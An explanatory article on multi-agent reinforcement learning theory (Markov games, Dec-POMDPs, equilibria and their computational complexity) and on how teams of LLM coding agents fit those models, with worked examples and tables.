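# Multi-agent reinforcement learning: its theory and what it says about teams of language-model agents

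## What a multi-agent learning problem is, and how a team of language models fits it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies agents learning by trial and error in an environment that other learning agents also change. It combines the older fields of reinforcement learning, which studies a single learner, and game theory, which studies several decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Researchers have applied it to games, robotics and traffic control, and more recently to teams of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

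### One learner, then two

The single-agent problem goes by the name of Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a number r, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with odds that depend only on s and a. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its next action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what it has seen so far. Later rewards usually count for less: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its size. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there. For example:

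- A job that pays 1 at every step forever has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 when γ is 0.9.
- A job that pays 8 now and nothing later has the value 8, so the first job is better; at γ = 0.8 the first job is worth only 5, and the order flips.

An agent that does not know the odds or the rewards has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, the ancestor of many current methods, keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and after every step corrects one entry:

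Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just experienced and what the table predicted, and the learning rate α sets how much the entry changes. For a single agent that sees the full state, the table provably converges, given enough exploration and a shrinking α (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

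That proof assumes the environment's rules stay fixed, and a second learner breaks that assumption. Suppose two agents each pick a door, left or right, and each gets a reward of 1 if they pick the same one. While the partner picks left 80% of the time, the first agent's expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and the estimates in its table move toward those values. But the partner is updating its own table too. If a run of mismatches leads the partner to pick right 80% of the time, the expected reward for left falls to 0.2 and the first agent's estimates are out of date, even though the doors and rewards haven't changed. This is called *non-stationarity*, meaning that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too.

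Amato points out that an agent that runs Q-learning while ignoring the others still learns from data they helped produce, so its estimates average over their behavior during training. If the others keep their policies fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with the others' memories as part of the hidden state. If they learn too, the problem changes during training and Q-learning may never converge.

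Correct values would not be enough either. Suppose both agents work out that left and right are each worth 1, provided that the partner does its part. Each agent's table then shows a tie, and nothing in the tables would make both agents break it the same way. They need a *convention*, an arbitrary choice that works only if all agents make the same one.

### Two formal models

The standard model for several agents that all see the state is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. It is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ⟩:

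- I is the set of agents, or players.
- S is the set of states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action, **a**.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- Rᵢ(s, **a**) is agent i's reward, which depends on what everyone does.
- γ is the discount factor.

With only one agent, this is a Markov decision process, and with only one state, it is a repeated game whose payoffs can be written in a table.

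Teams usually need a different model, because the members want the same thing but see different parts of the world. The decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. The symbols I, S, Aᵢ, T and γ mean what they meant above. The rest are these:

- R(s, **a**) is a single reward that the whole team shares.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
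- O(**a**, s′, **o**) is the probability that the agents receive the observations **o**, one each, after joint action **a** has led to state s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.

No agent sees the state. Agent i has only its *history* hᵢ, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. A solution is a joint policy, one πᵢ per agent, with the highest expected total reward. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation is easier to find, but Amato notes that it can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. Finding the best joint policy is much harder than solving the single-agent problem. If the agents have separate rewards, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, of which the Dec-POMDP is the special case where all agents share one reward.

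### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

How the agents' rewards relate to each other matters as much as what each agent observes. In each table below, the first number is the row player's reward and the second is the column player's.

With a *shared reward*, all players gain and lose together. Two programmers, one writing a lookup function and the other writing the code that calls it, must agree on whether the function returns a list or a dictionary:

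| Coordination game | List | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| **List** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Dictionary** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

With *opposed rewards*, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin, and the row player wins if the sides match:

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Most situations have *mixed motives*. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is also the simplest *social dilemma*, a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

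| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independently chosen policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has both players choose a side at random with equal odds, because if each stuck to one side, the loser would switch. The coordination game has three equilibria: both players choose "list", both choose "dictionary", or each flips its own coin, in which case they match half the time and earn 0.5 on average. The third is worse for both players than the other two, but neither can improve on it alone.

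The players do better with a shared signal. Suppose a mediator flips one coin in public view and tells both players "list" or both "dictionary". Following the advice earns 1 every time, and a player who expects the other to follow it has no reason to deviate. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player its own part, and no player gains by deviating after hearing its part. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no player gains by switching to a fixed action chosen before seeing any recommendation.

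In games with two actions per player, these two conditions are equivalent, because a player who commits to "list" in advance changes its play only when the advice would have been "dictionary". With a third action, they can differ. Suppose each programmer can also wait, which earns that programmer 0, while one who writes code as the other waits earns 1. The mediator recommends list to both with probability 0.4, dictionary to both with 0.4, and waiting to both with 0.2. Following the advice earns 0.8 on average and committing to "list" beforehand earns 0.6, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to wait knows that the other will wait too, and would earn 1 by writing code instead. The weaker notion matters because some theorems about learning guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

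### A coding team as a Dec-POMDP

An LLM agent is a language model inside a program called the *harness*. The harness feeds the model text, carries out the tool calls in its output (such as opening a file or running a command), and adds the results to its context, the text the model reads before each response. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) models one such agent with the single-agent version of the formalism, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an action is either text or a tool call and only the reward at the end counts.

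The formalism fits a team in which an *orchestrator* splits up the work, hands it to two coding agents, A and B, and combines the results. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up of this kind, in which the orchestrator receives two change requests for one repository and must delegate each to a separate agent without writing code itself.

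| In the model | In the coding team |
|---|---|
| Agents I | The orchestrator, A and B |
| State s | The repository, each working copy, the hidden tests, and what the users really want |
| Observation oᵢ | New text in one agent's context: a request, a message, a file, an error |
| History hᵢ | Roughly the contents of that agent's context |
| Action aᵢ | One response, with any messages and tool calls in it |
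| Transition T and observation rule O | The harness, the file system, the merge step and the users' replies |
| Reward R | 1 if the merged code passes the tests for both requests, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon H | The limit on turns |

In one of the paper's examples, two requests require changes to the same line of code. Request A asks for sorting that ignores upper and lower case, and request B asks for an option to sort in descending order. If the orchestrator only forwards each request to its coder, coder A's history contains nothing about descending order and coder B's contains nothing about case. They rewrite the line in different ways, and each version works alone. The merge fails and the whole team gets 0, even though each coder responded appropriately to its own history. A single sentence from the orchestrator to each coder would have changed both histories and might have changed both edits.

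The mapping above follows a small group of researchers who train LLMs with these methods. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the observation as a prompt and the action as a complete response. It splits the state into a part that the reward can use and the user's situation, which nobody can observe directly. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) makes messages part of the action and represents the history in a fixed-length context window.

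These problems differ from the textbook ones in size. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the possible actions as |V|^M, where V is the vocabulary of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and M is the longest response. With 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, that makes 10^5000 actions per turn, too many for a table of Q-values. Treating each token as an action reduces the number of choices to 100,000 but makes the horizon a thousand times longer and leaves most steps without a meaningful reward. The 2025 paper treated whole responses as actions and called the best way to model the problem an open question. A third option is to limit the actions by hand. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) gives planners,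 coders and testers a short list of steps such as "unit-test", "repair" and "finalize".

### Where the fit is loose

The Dec-POMDP is useful only if the agents know different things, so the first thing to check in any real team is each agent's history. In many popular frameworks, every agent reads the full transcript, which Amato likens to centralized control, where one decision-maker chooses every agent's actions. Where the agents' contexts do differ, they are imperfect histories, because a long job overflows the context window and the harness must drop or summarize the oldest text.

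Timing also fits only roughly. In a Dec-POMDP, all agents act simultaneously at each step. In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark in which two coding agents build different features in one repository, each agent can send messages and run commands at any time, up to a limit of 100 actions, and a message appears in the recipient's next prompt. In Feng, Zheng and colleagues' *Dr. MAS* (2026), one agent acts per step. Theorists have extended the model to actions of unequal length, so choosing the right variant resolves the mismatch.

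The reward is a more serious problem. Outside a benchmark there is rarely a hidden test suite, and nobody writes down what the team should maximize. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) models this by assuming that a reward exists but the learner gets only preferences between outcomes. A shared reward may not exist at all, however. Mediratta and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that work for different developers who may not know of each other, and they scored joint success on the assumption that the final code should serve both developers. That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark, but the developers' interests may still differ. If agent A's developer does not care whether agent B's feature survives, the right model is a game with mixed motives.

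Researchers can also supply the payoffs themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents on an L × L grid sometimes claim the same goal. The paper turns each conflict into a common-interest game in which every agent names who should have the goal. The shared payoff includes a penalty of 0.75L if the claims conflict and 0.375L if nobody takes the goal. An equilibrium of this game depends on payoffs that the researchers chose, not the agents, so experiments are needed to tell whether it describes what the agents do.

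In that study each agent was a copy of the same LLM, which raises another difficulty. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Feng and colleagues describe teams in which all agents share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and differ only in their role prompts. Training the coder then also changes the tester, so training can't change one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, as the definition requires. Copies are likely to make similar choices, which helps when the task is to choose alike. When they must choose differently, such as when deciding which of two agents edits a file, copies with the same context can differ only by chance until someone gives them different names or roles.

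The largest gap between LLM teams and a multi-agent learning problem is that most of these teams do not learn. Their agents' policies come from each model's earlier training and from a prompt. Amato observes that the best-known systems do not optimize a return and follow an interaction protocol fixed by hand, and *s³* (2026) also finds that most LLM teams fix how their agents interact. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) suggests that many are better described as distributed LLM applications than as multi-agent systems in the classical sense.

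In one excerpt from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had to decide whether a light should stand for a cat or a dog. It wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", guessed that "on" usually goes with the first option, and weighed a possible 10 points against a safe 5. The model had to guess the convention from general knowledge, whereas a pair trained together would have settled it over many rounds of play.

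Non-stationarity in the strict sense is mainly a problem for LLMs during joint training. Once weights and prompts are fixed, an agent's partners follow fixed rules. Their behavior still changes during a job because their histories grow, but the Dec-POMDP already covers this. Results about learning dynamics therefore apply only when an agent is learning, while results about partial information apply whenever agents have different contexts, which is common.

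### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof guarantees its result only when its assumptions are met. The proof that Q-learning converges, for example, no longer applies once a second agent is learning too. Researchers can use simulations to test methods where the assumptions fail. They know the true state and reward and can rerun the whole history with a different random seed, so they can identify causes. But the agents in these simulations are mostly small networks with few actions to choose from and no knowledge of the world beyond the game, so LLMs may fail differently.

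Training runs with LLMs narrow that gap somewhat, but any weakness in the reward carries over to the results. When Liu and colleagues trained two small models to write a short and a long summary of the same post, the reward measured length, overlap in vocabulary and the use of transition words. A higher score therefore shows that joint training moved the pair toward those targets, but not that readers would prefer the summaries.

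In a controlled test, Mediratta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of requests that called for clashing edits to the same code. One agent with both requests satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents working in parallel, each with one request and unaware of the other, satisfied both in 16% of the same cases. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the drop must come from splitting the information and the work. The researchers kept only pairs whose separate solutions cannot simply be merged, so we can infer little from the size of the drop about how often ordinary work goes wrong.

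Estimating how often parallel changes clash requires data from real projects. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) found that 97% of parallel changes interfered with each other on tasks built to provoke a clash, but that unresolved clashes seemed to be rare in pairs of changes from real project histories. The two findings are compatible because the changes from real projects had already been through human review, and the data don't show how many conflicts reviewers removed. The paper's proposed next step is to measure this by observing parallel work before review.

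## Theorems about equilibria: which exist, and which can be computed or learned

The theory of Markov games is strongest when the players' rewards are opposed. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that every two-player zero-sum discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a *value* in each state. The row player can guarantee itself that amount however the column player behaves, and the column player can prevent it from getting more. Both players also have optimal *stationary* strategies, which set the action probabilities from the current state alone, ignoring the history and the number of steps played (recounted in Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*).

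### Shapley's operator

In a one-shot zero-sum game with payoff matrix M, the most that the row player can guarantee itself is

val(M) = max over x of min over b of Σ x(a) M(a, b)

Here x is the row player's set of action probabilities, b is the column player's action, and the sum runs over the row player's actions a. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s) in which both players must randomize, this equals (ps − qr) / (p + s − q − r).

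Shapley reduced the long game to a series of these one-shot games. Start with any guess v(s) for the value of each state. In each state, build a matrix that adds the immediate reward to the discounted guess for whatever comes next:

M(a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s, a, b, s′) v(s′)

Then replace v(s) with val(M). This replacement, carried out in all states at once, is the Shapley operator.

The operator is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the matrices built from them differ by at most γd in every entry. A strategy that guarantees z in one matrix guarantees at least z − γd in the other, so the values of the matrices also differ by at most γd. Repeating the step therefore leads from any starting guess to the same fixed point. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) describes Shapley's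 existence proof as resting on this property.

One example is a game with two states, X and Y, and γ = 0.5. In X, each player picks heads or tails. The table gives the next state and the amount the column player pays the row player.

| State X | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 4, then Y | 0, then X |
| **Tails** | 0, then X | 6, then X |

In Y the players have no choice to make, the reward is 0, and play returns to X. If we first guess that both states have value 0, the first matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 6) and value 24/10 = 2.4. In the second round, staying in X adds 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, so the rows become (4, 1.2) and (1.2, 7.2), with value 3.11. In the same round, the value of Y rises to 1.2 because Y leads back to X.

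| Round | v(X) | v(Y) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.11 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The error at least halves each round, as the proof requires. If only the immediate reward counted, both players would choose heads with probability 0.6, but taking future rewards into account raises this to 2/3 at the fixed point.

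Convergence slows as γ approaches 1. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 7 rounds at γ = 0.5 and 459 at γ = 0.99. If players care about their average reward over an endless game, there is no discounting to drive the contraction, and near-optimal strategies may need unlimited memory. Asadi and Chatterjee show that approximate values of such a game have short certificates that can be checked quickly, but nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the value. For the easier case where players take turns, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, cite a recent OpenAI algorithm that finds the states with nonnegative value in 2^O((log L)²) steps on an input of length L, which is slightly worse than polynomial.

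### From zero-sum to general-sum games

Shapley's operator needs the rewards and the transition odds. Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) estimates the same values from experience. It keeps an entry for every state and *pair* of actions and changes one term of Q-learning:

Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ val(Q(s′)) − Q(s, a, b) ]

Here Q(s′) is the matrix of current estimates for the new state. Ordinary Q-learning would instead use the maximum over the agent's own actions, which assumes that the rest of the world has fixed rules. Minimax-Q assumes that the opponent tries to minimize the agent's payoff, so its target doesn't change when the opponent learns. It converges given enough exploration and a shrinking α. But the learned strategy is cautious. In matching pennies, it plays heads half the time even against an opponent who always shows heads.

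None of this carries over directly when rewards are not opposed. The coordination game in the previous section has equilibria worth 1 and 0.5 to each player, so no single number can replace val(M), and the contraction argument does not apply. Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that discounted general-sum games still have Nash equilibria, according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), and for finite games these can be stationary. But the proof uses a topological fixed-point theorem, which shows that an equilibrium exists without giving a practical way to find it. Without discounting, it is still an open question whether every finite game with three or more players has an equilibrium payoff that holds for all sufficiently long horizons.

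### Why Nash equilibria are hard to compute

PPAD is a complexity class of problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be hard. It consists of the problems that reduce to EndOfALine, which is set in a huge but finite directed graph. Each node has at most one edge in and one edge out, and two small programs compute the node after any node and the node before it. Given a node with an edge out but none in, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the graph is finite, so the path from the given node has to end somewhere. But if node names are 100 bits long, following that path could take almost 2^100 steps.

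Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for such games, follows a path of this kind. More surprisingly, every problem in PPAD can be reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium, which makes finding one *PPAD-complete*. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two-player games. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, outlines such a reduction. It first encodes the paths in a continuous function f from a cube to itself, so that any fixed point of f reveals an endpoint. Alice and Bob then each choose a point in the cube. Alice wants to match Bob's point, and Bob wants to match f of Alice's point. They are in equilibrium only when both choose the same fixed point of f, so finding an equilibrium solves the original problem.

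This is evidence about worst cases. If PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, no method can find equilibria quickly in every game. Many games are still easy to solve, including the prisoner's dilemma.

Approximate equilibria are only somewhat easier to compute. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta observed that if each player samples about (log N)/ε² actions from its equilibrium strategy, where N is the number of actions, then playing uniformly at random from those samples is approximately an equilibrium. Searching through all such samples takes time N^O((log N)/ε²). *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that this running time is close to the best possible, under assumptions discussed below in the section on the refuted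 hypothesis.

Approximate equilibria become harder to compute as the number of players grows. Polynomial-time algorithms guarantee about ε = 0.31 with two players, but for a fixed number k of players the standard guarantee is only 1 − 1/k. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this decline is probably unavoidable. Under the same kind of assumption, for any fixed ε below 1, there is a constant number of players for which an ε-approximate equilibrium is hard to find. The problem stays hard even if a fixed fraction of the players are allowed to gain more than ε by changing strategy.

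### Why correlated equilibria are easy in one-shot games

Correlated equilibria avoid this difficulty because the unknown is a single distribution over joint actions. Write p(a, b) for the probability that the mediator recommends a to the row player and b to the column player, and u for the row player's payoff. Coarse correlated equilibrium requires, for every fixed alternative a′,

Σ p(a, b) [ u(a, b) − u(a′, b) ] ≥ 0

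where the sum runs over all joint actions, and the same for the column player. A correlated equilibrium requires the inequality separately for each recommended action a. In both cases the unknowns p(a, b) appear only multiplied by known payoffs, so the conditions form a linear program, and standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time. For two players with three actions each, there are nine unknowns and six inequalities in the coarse case, besides the requirement that p be a probability distribution.

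A Nash equilibrium also requires players to choose independently, so that p(a, b) = x(a) y(b). The program then contains products of unknowns, so it is no longer linear, and the problem goes from easy to PPAD-complete.

Players can also reach a coarse correlated equilibrium without a mediator who solves the program. If each player's average *regret* goes to zero, meaning that it would have gained almost nothing per round by always playing the best single action in hindsight, then their joint play, averaged over time, approaches such an equilibrium. The next section covers learning rules that achieve this.

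### What changes when the game has states

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that coarse correlated equilibria, which are easy to compute in one-shot games, are hard to compute in Markov games if the policy has to be stationary. Finding a stationary equilibrium that holds from every starting state is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a constant error ε.

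The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player acts in each state. There are therefore no simultaneous actions to correlate, so coarse correlated and Nash equilibria coincide. Each state offers two actions, and the probability of choosing the second represents a signal on a wire of a circuit. The rewards and transitions ensure that every gate computes correctly, up to a small error, in any stationary equilibrium. Finding such an equilibrium then amounts to finding consistent signals for a circuit with loops, which is known to be PPAD-hard.

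The same paper also proves hardness under a weaker requirement, that players be satisfied on average over the starting states, when the permitted error shrinks with the number of states. For a constant error, the proof assumed the conjecture that the circuit problem stays hard even if a small fraction of the gates may fail, known as PCP for PPAD. OpenAI proved this conjecture in September 2026, as Deng and colleagues report, so the constant-error result no longer needs that assumption.

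The obstacle disappears if the policy may also depend on the step number. An algorithm can then cut the game off after H steps and work backward. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, and the algorithm solves its linear program to find the players' payoffs. At each earlier step, it adds the discounted payoffs from the next step to the immediate rewards and solves again. If rewards are at most 1 in size and values are scaled to the same range, the cut-off loses at most about ε when H is log(1/ε)/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, that means 10 steps at γ = 0.5 and 461 at γ = 0.99. The resulting policy is *non-stationary*, since players can behave differently in the same state at steps 3 and 4.

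Stationarity is not a natural requirement for LLM agents, because an agent's context usually contains the earlier turns, so it can tell an early step from a late one. The hardness theorem therefore applies to a kind of solution that these agents don't need. It also shows that a learning method that stores one fixed distribution per state can face a hard search problem even when another solution is easier to find.

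### The curse of many agents

Working backward requires knowing the game. Learning the game from play can require very many samples, because the number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts. Ten agents with 10 actions each have 10^10 joint actions, and an algorithm that estimates a value for each needs at least that many samples per state. Theorists call this problem the *curse of many agents*.

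*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games with a Large Number of Players Sample-Efficiently?* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) replaced the product of the agents' action-set sizes with the size of the largest single action set. Each agent stores an estimate for the state rather than for every joint action, and chooses among its own actions with a *bandit* algorithm, which keeps regret low however the payoffs change. The agent treats the others' behavior as part of those changing payoffs, so it doesn't need a table of what they might do. With 10 agents and 10 actions each, this reduces the number from 10^10 to 10.

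Daskalakis and colleagues point out that policies learned this way were not Markov. To follow one, the players had to rely on more than the current state and step, for example by replaying decisions from randomly chosen past episodes. Their own algorithm, SPoCMAR, outputs a policy that depends only on the current state and step. It works backward through the steps, with each player running a bandit algorithm in every state. To keep gathering data from states that are hard to reach, it stores policies that reach each known state and reuses them. It treats states it has not yet explored as if they gave the maximum reward, which encourages the players to visit them. The players need a shared source of random numbers but no central controller.

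The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, H the number of steps and Aᵢ the number of actions available to agent i.

| Result | What the agents learn | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Song, Mei and Bai | Coarse correlated equilibrium | H⁵ S max Aᵢ / ε² |
| Song, Mei and Bai | Correlated equilibrium | H⁶ S max Aᵢ² / ε² |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Coarse correlated equilibrium, Markov policy | H¹⁰ S³ max Aᵢ / ε³ |

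With 100 states, 10 steps, 10 actions per agent and ε = 0.1, the first bound comes to 10^10 episodes and the last to 10^20. These are worst-case upper bounds, and practical learning can be much faster, so they don't predict how many episodes training will need. In 2022, Li, Chi, Wei and Chen reduced the requirement to H⁴ S Σ Aᵢ / ε² samples for learners that can query a simulator from any state, which is the best possible for a fixed number of players up to logarithmic factors. Chen, Chi and colleagues, including Li and Wei, write in their 2026 monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that complete results of this sort exist only in relatively basic settings, even for a single agent, and they treat competitive multi-agent learning as an extension.

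All of these bounds also assume that the agents can list their states and actions. The coding agents in the previous section had about 10^5000 possible responses per turn, so a bound proportional to the largest action set is too large to be useful for them. Song, Mei and Bai solved the problem of having many agents, but LLM agents also have far too many actions each. Any learning guarantee for them would have to use some structure in language that makes similar responses have similar results.

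### Choosing among several equilibria

Some games avoid the hardness results because the players' incentives all point the same way. A Markov game is a *Markov potential game* if there is a single function Φ of the joint policy such that, whenever one player changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as Φ does:

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and the equation must hold from every starting state. The simplest case is a team with one shared reward, where Φ is the team's value. A joint policy that maximizes Φ is a Nash equilibrium, and players who take turns improving their own rewards also raise Φ. Song, Mei and Bai showed that agents can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games from a number of episodes that grows with the *sum* of the players' action counts.

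But we can't infer from this which equilibrium they will learn. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 0.75. Learners that start by choosing at random face p = 0.5, where stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so they drift toward hare. Once both hunt hare, neither can do better by switching alone.

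This game also has a potential function Φ, which is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise. Φ is highest at the worse equilibrium, so even an algorithm that found its global maximum would give each player 3 instead of 4.

Coordinating on the stag hunt is even harder for larger groups. If the hunt succeeds only when everyone joins, and the hunters decide independently, each hunter in a group of five needs each of the others to join with probability above 0.93. In a group of ten, that probability must be above 0.97.

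Researchers have tried several ways to steer learning toward the better equilibrium:

- **Share the reward.** If each hunter receives the pair's total, the payoffs become 8 for two stag hunters, 6 for two hare hunters and 3 for one of each. Stag is now better when p is above 0.375, so learners that start at random move toward it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) studied this idea in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*.
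- **Learn optimistically.** In hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, an agent raises its estimates quickly after good results and lowers them slowly after bad ones. A hunter who has once earned 4 from a stag then keeps trying for it. The weakness is that in a noisy game the agent can mistake luck for a good joint action.
- **Assume that partners will cooperate.** Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht's Pareto Actor-Critic trains each agent as if the others will choose whatever is best for it. This makes sense in games where all players agree on the best outcome, as they do here.
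- **Change the game during training.** Tang and colleagues' reward randomization (2021) trains agents on versions of the game with altered payoffs and then continues with the original. If a hare pays only 1, stag is better once p exceeds 0.25, and agents that learn to hunt stag there have no reason to switch when the hare's value returns to 3.

All four methods change how the agents are trained. The optimistic ones are risky with an outsider, because an agent that expects cooperation earns 0 whenever its partner hunts hare. A developer who controls a whole team can use these methods, but one whose agent meets other companies' agents usually can't.

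### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Computing a good equilibrium is hard in its own right, and the theory of this problem changed in October 2026. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) studied approximate equilibria with high social welfare, meaning a high total payoff. Its lower bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true when each of its clauses has three variables.

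OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on October 26, 2026, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make ETH false.

Braverman and colleagues' theorem is still valid as an implication, but its assumption is false, so it no longer gives a lower bound by itself. Most of the conclusion can be recovered, because they showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for their problem would solve SAT in time 2^Õ(√n), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The new algorithm is far slower than that. For a million variables, √n is 1,000, while the new algorithm's n/√log n is about 220,000.

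*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of repair systematic. It uses the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out solving satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for every constant ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this hypothesis. Applying the paper's method to Braverman and colleagues' reduction, which builds a game with about N = 2^√n actions, rules out algorithms that take N^((log N)^(1−ε)) steps. This bound is only slightly weaker than the original.

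Rubinstein's lower bound for finding *any* approximate Nash equilibrium used a separate assumption, ETH for PPAD, under which solving EndOfALine takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the size of the two circuits that describe the paths. The new algorithm applies to EndOfALine as well, because a 3-SAT formula of length proportional to n can express the statement that a node is an endpoint. By the bound in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026), this takes time 2^O(n/√log n) when n counts the circuits' gates. That would refute a version of the assumption without the tilde, as it does ETH. But the tilde allows the exponent to be n divided by some power of log n, so the algorithm does not refute the assumption as worded. Deng and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

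| Hardness result | Assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete | None; slow algorithms follow if PPAD ≠ P | Unchanged |
| Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard | The same; one version also used PCP for PPAD | Unchanged, and PCP for PPAD is now proved |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium: Rubinstein; Deng and colleagues | ETH for PPAD | Assumption not refuted |
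| Approximate Nash equilibrium with shrinking ε: Golowich | ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD | First not refuted, second proved |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium with high welfare: Braverman and colleagues | ETH | Assumption false; slightly weaker bound under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| Value of free games, a related two-player problem: Golowich | ETH | Assumption false |

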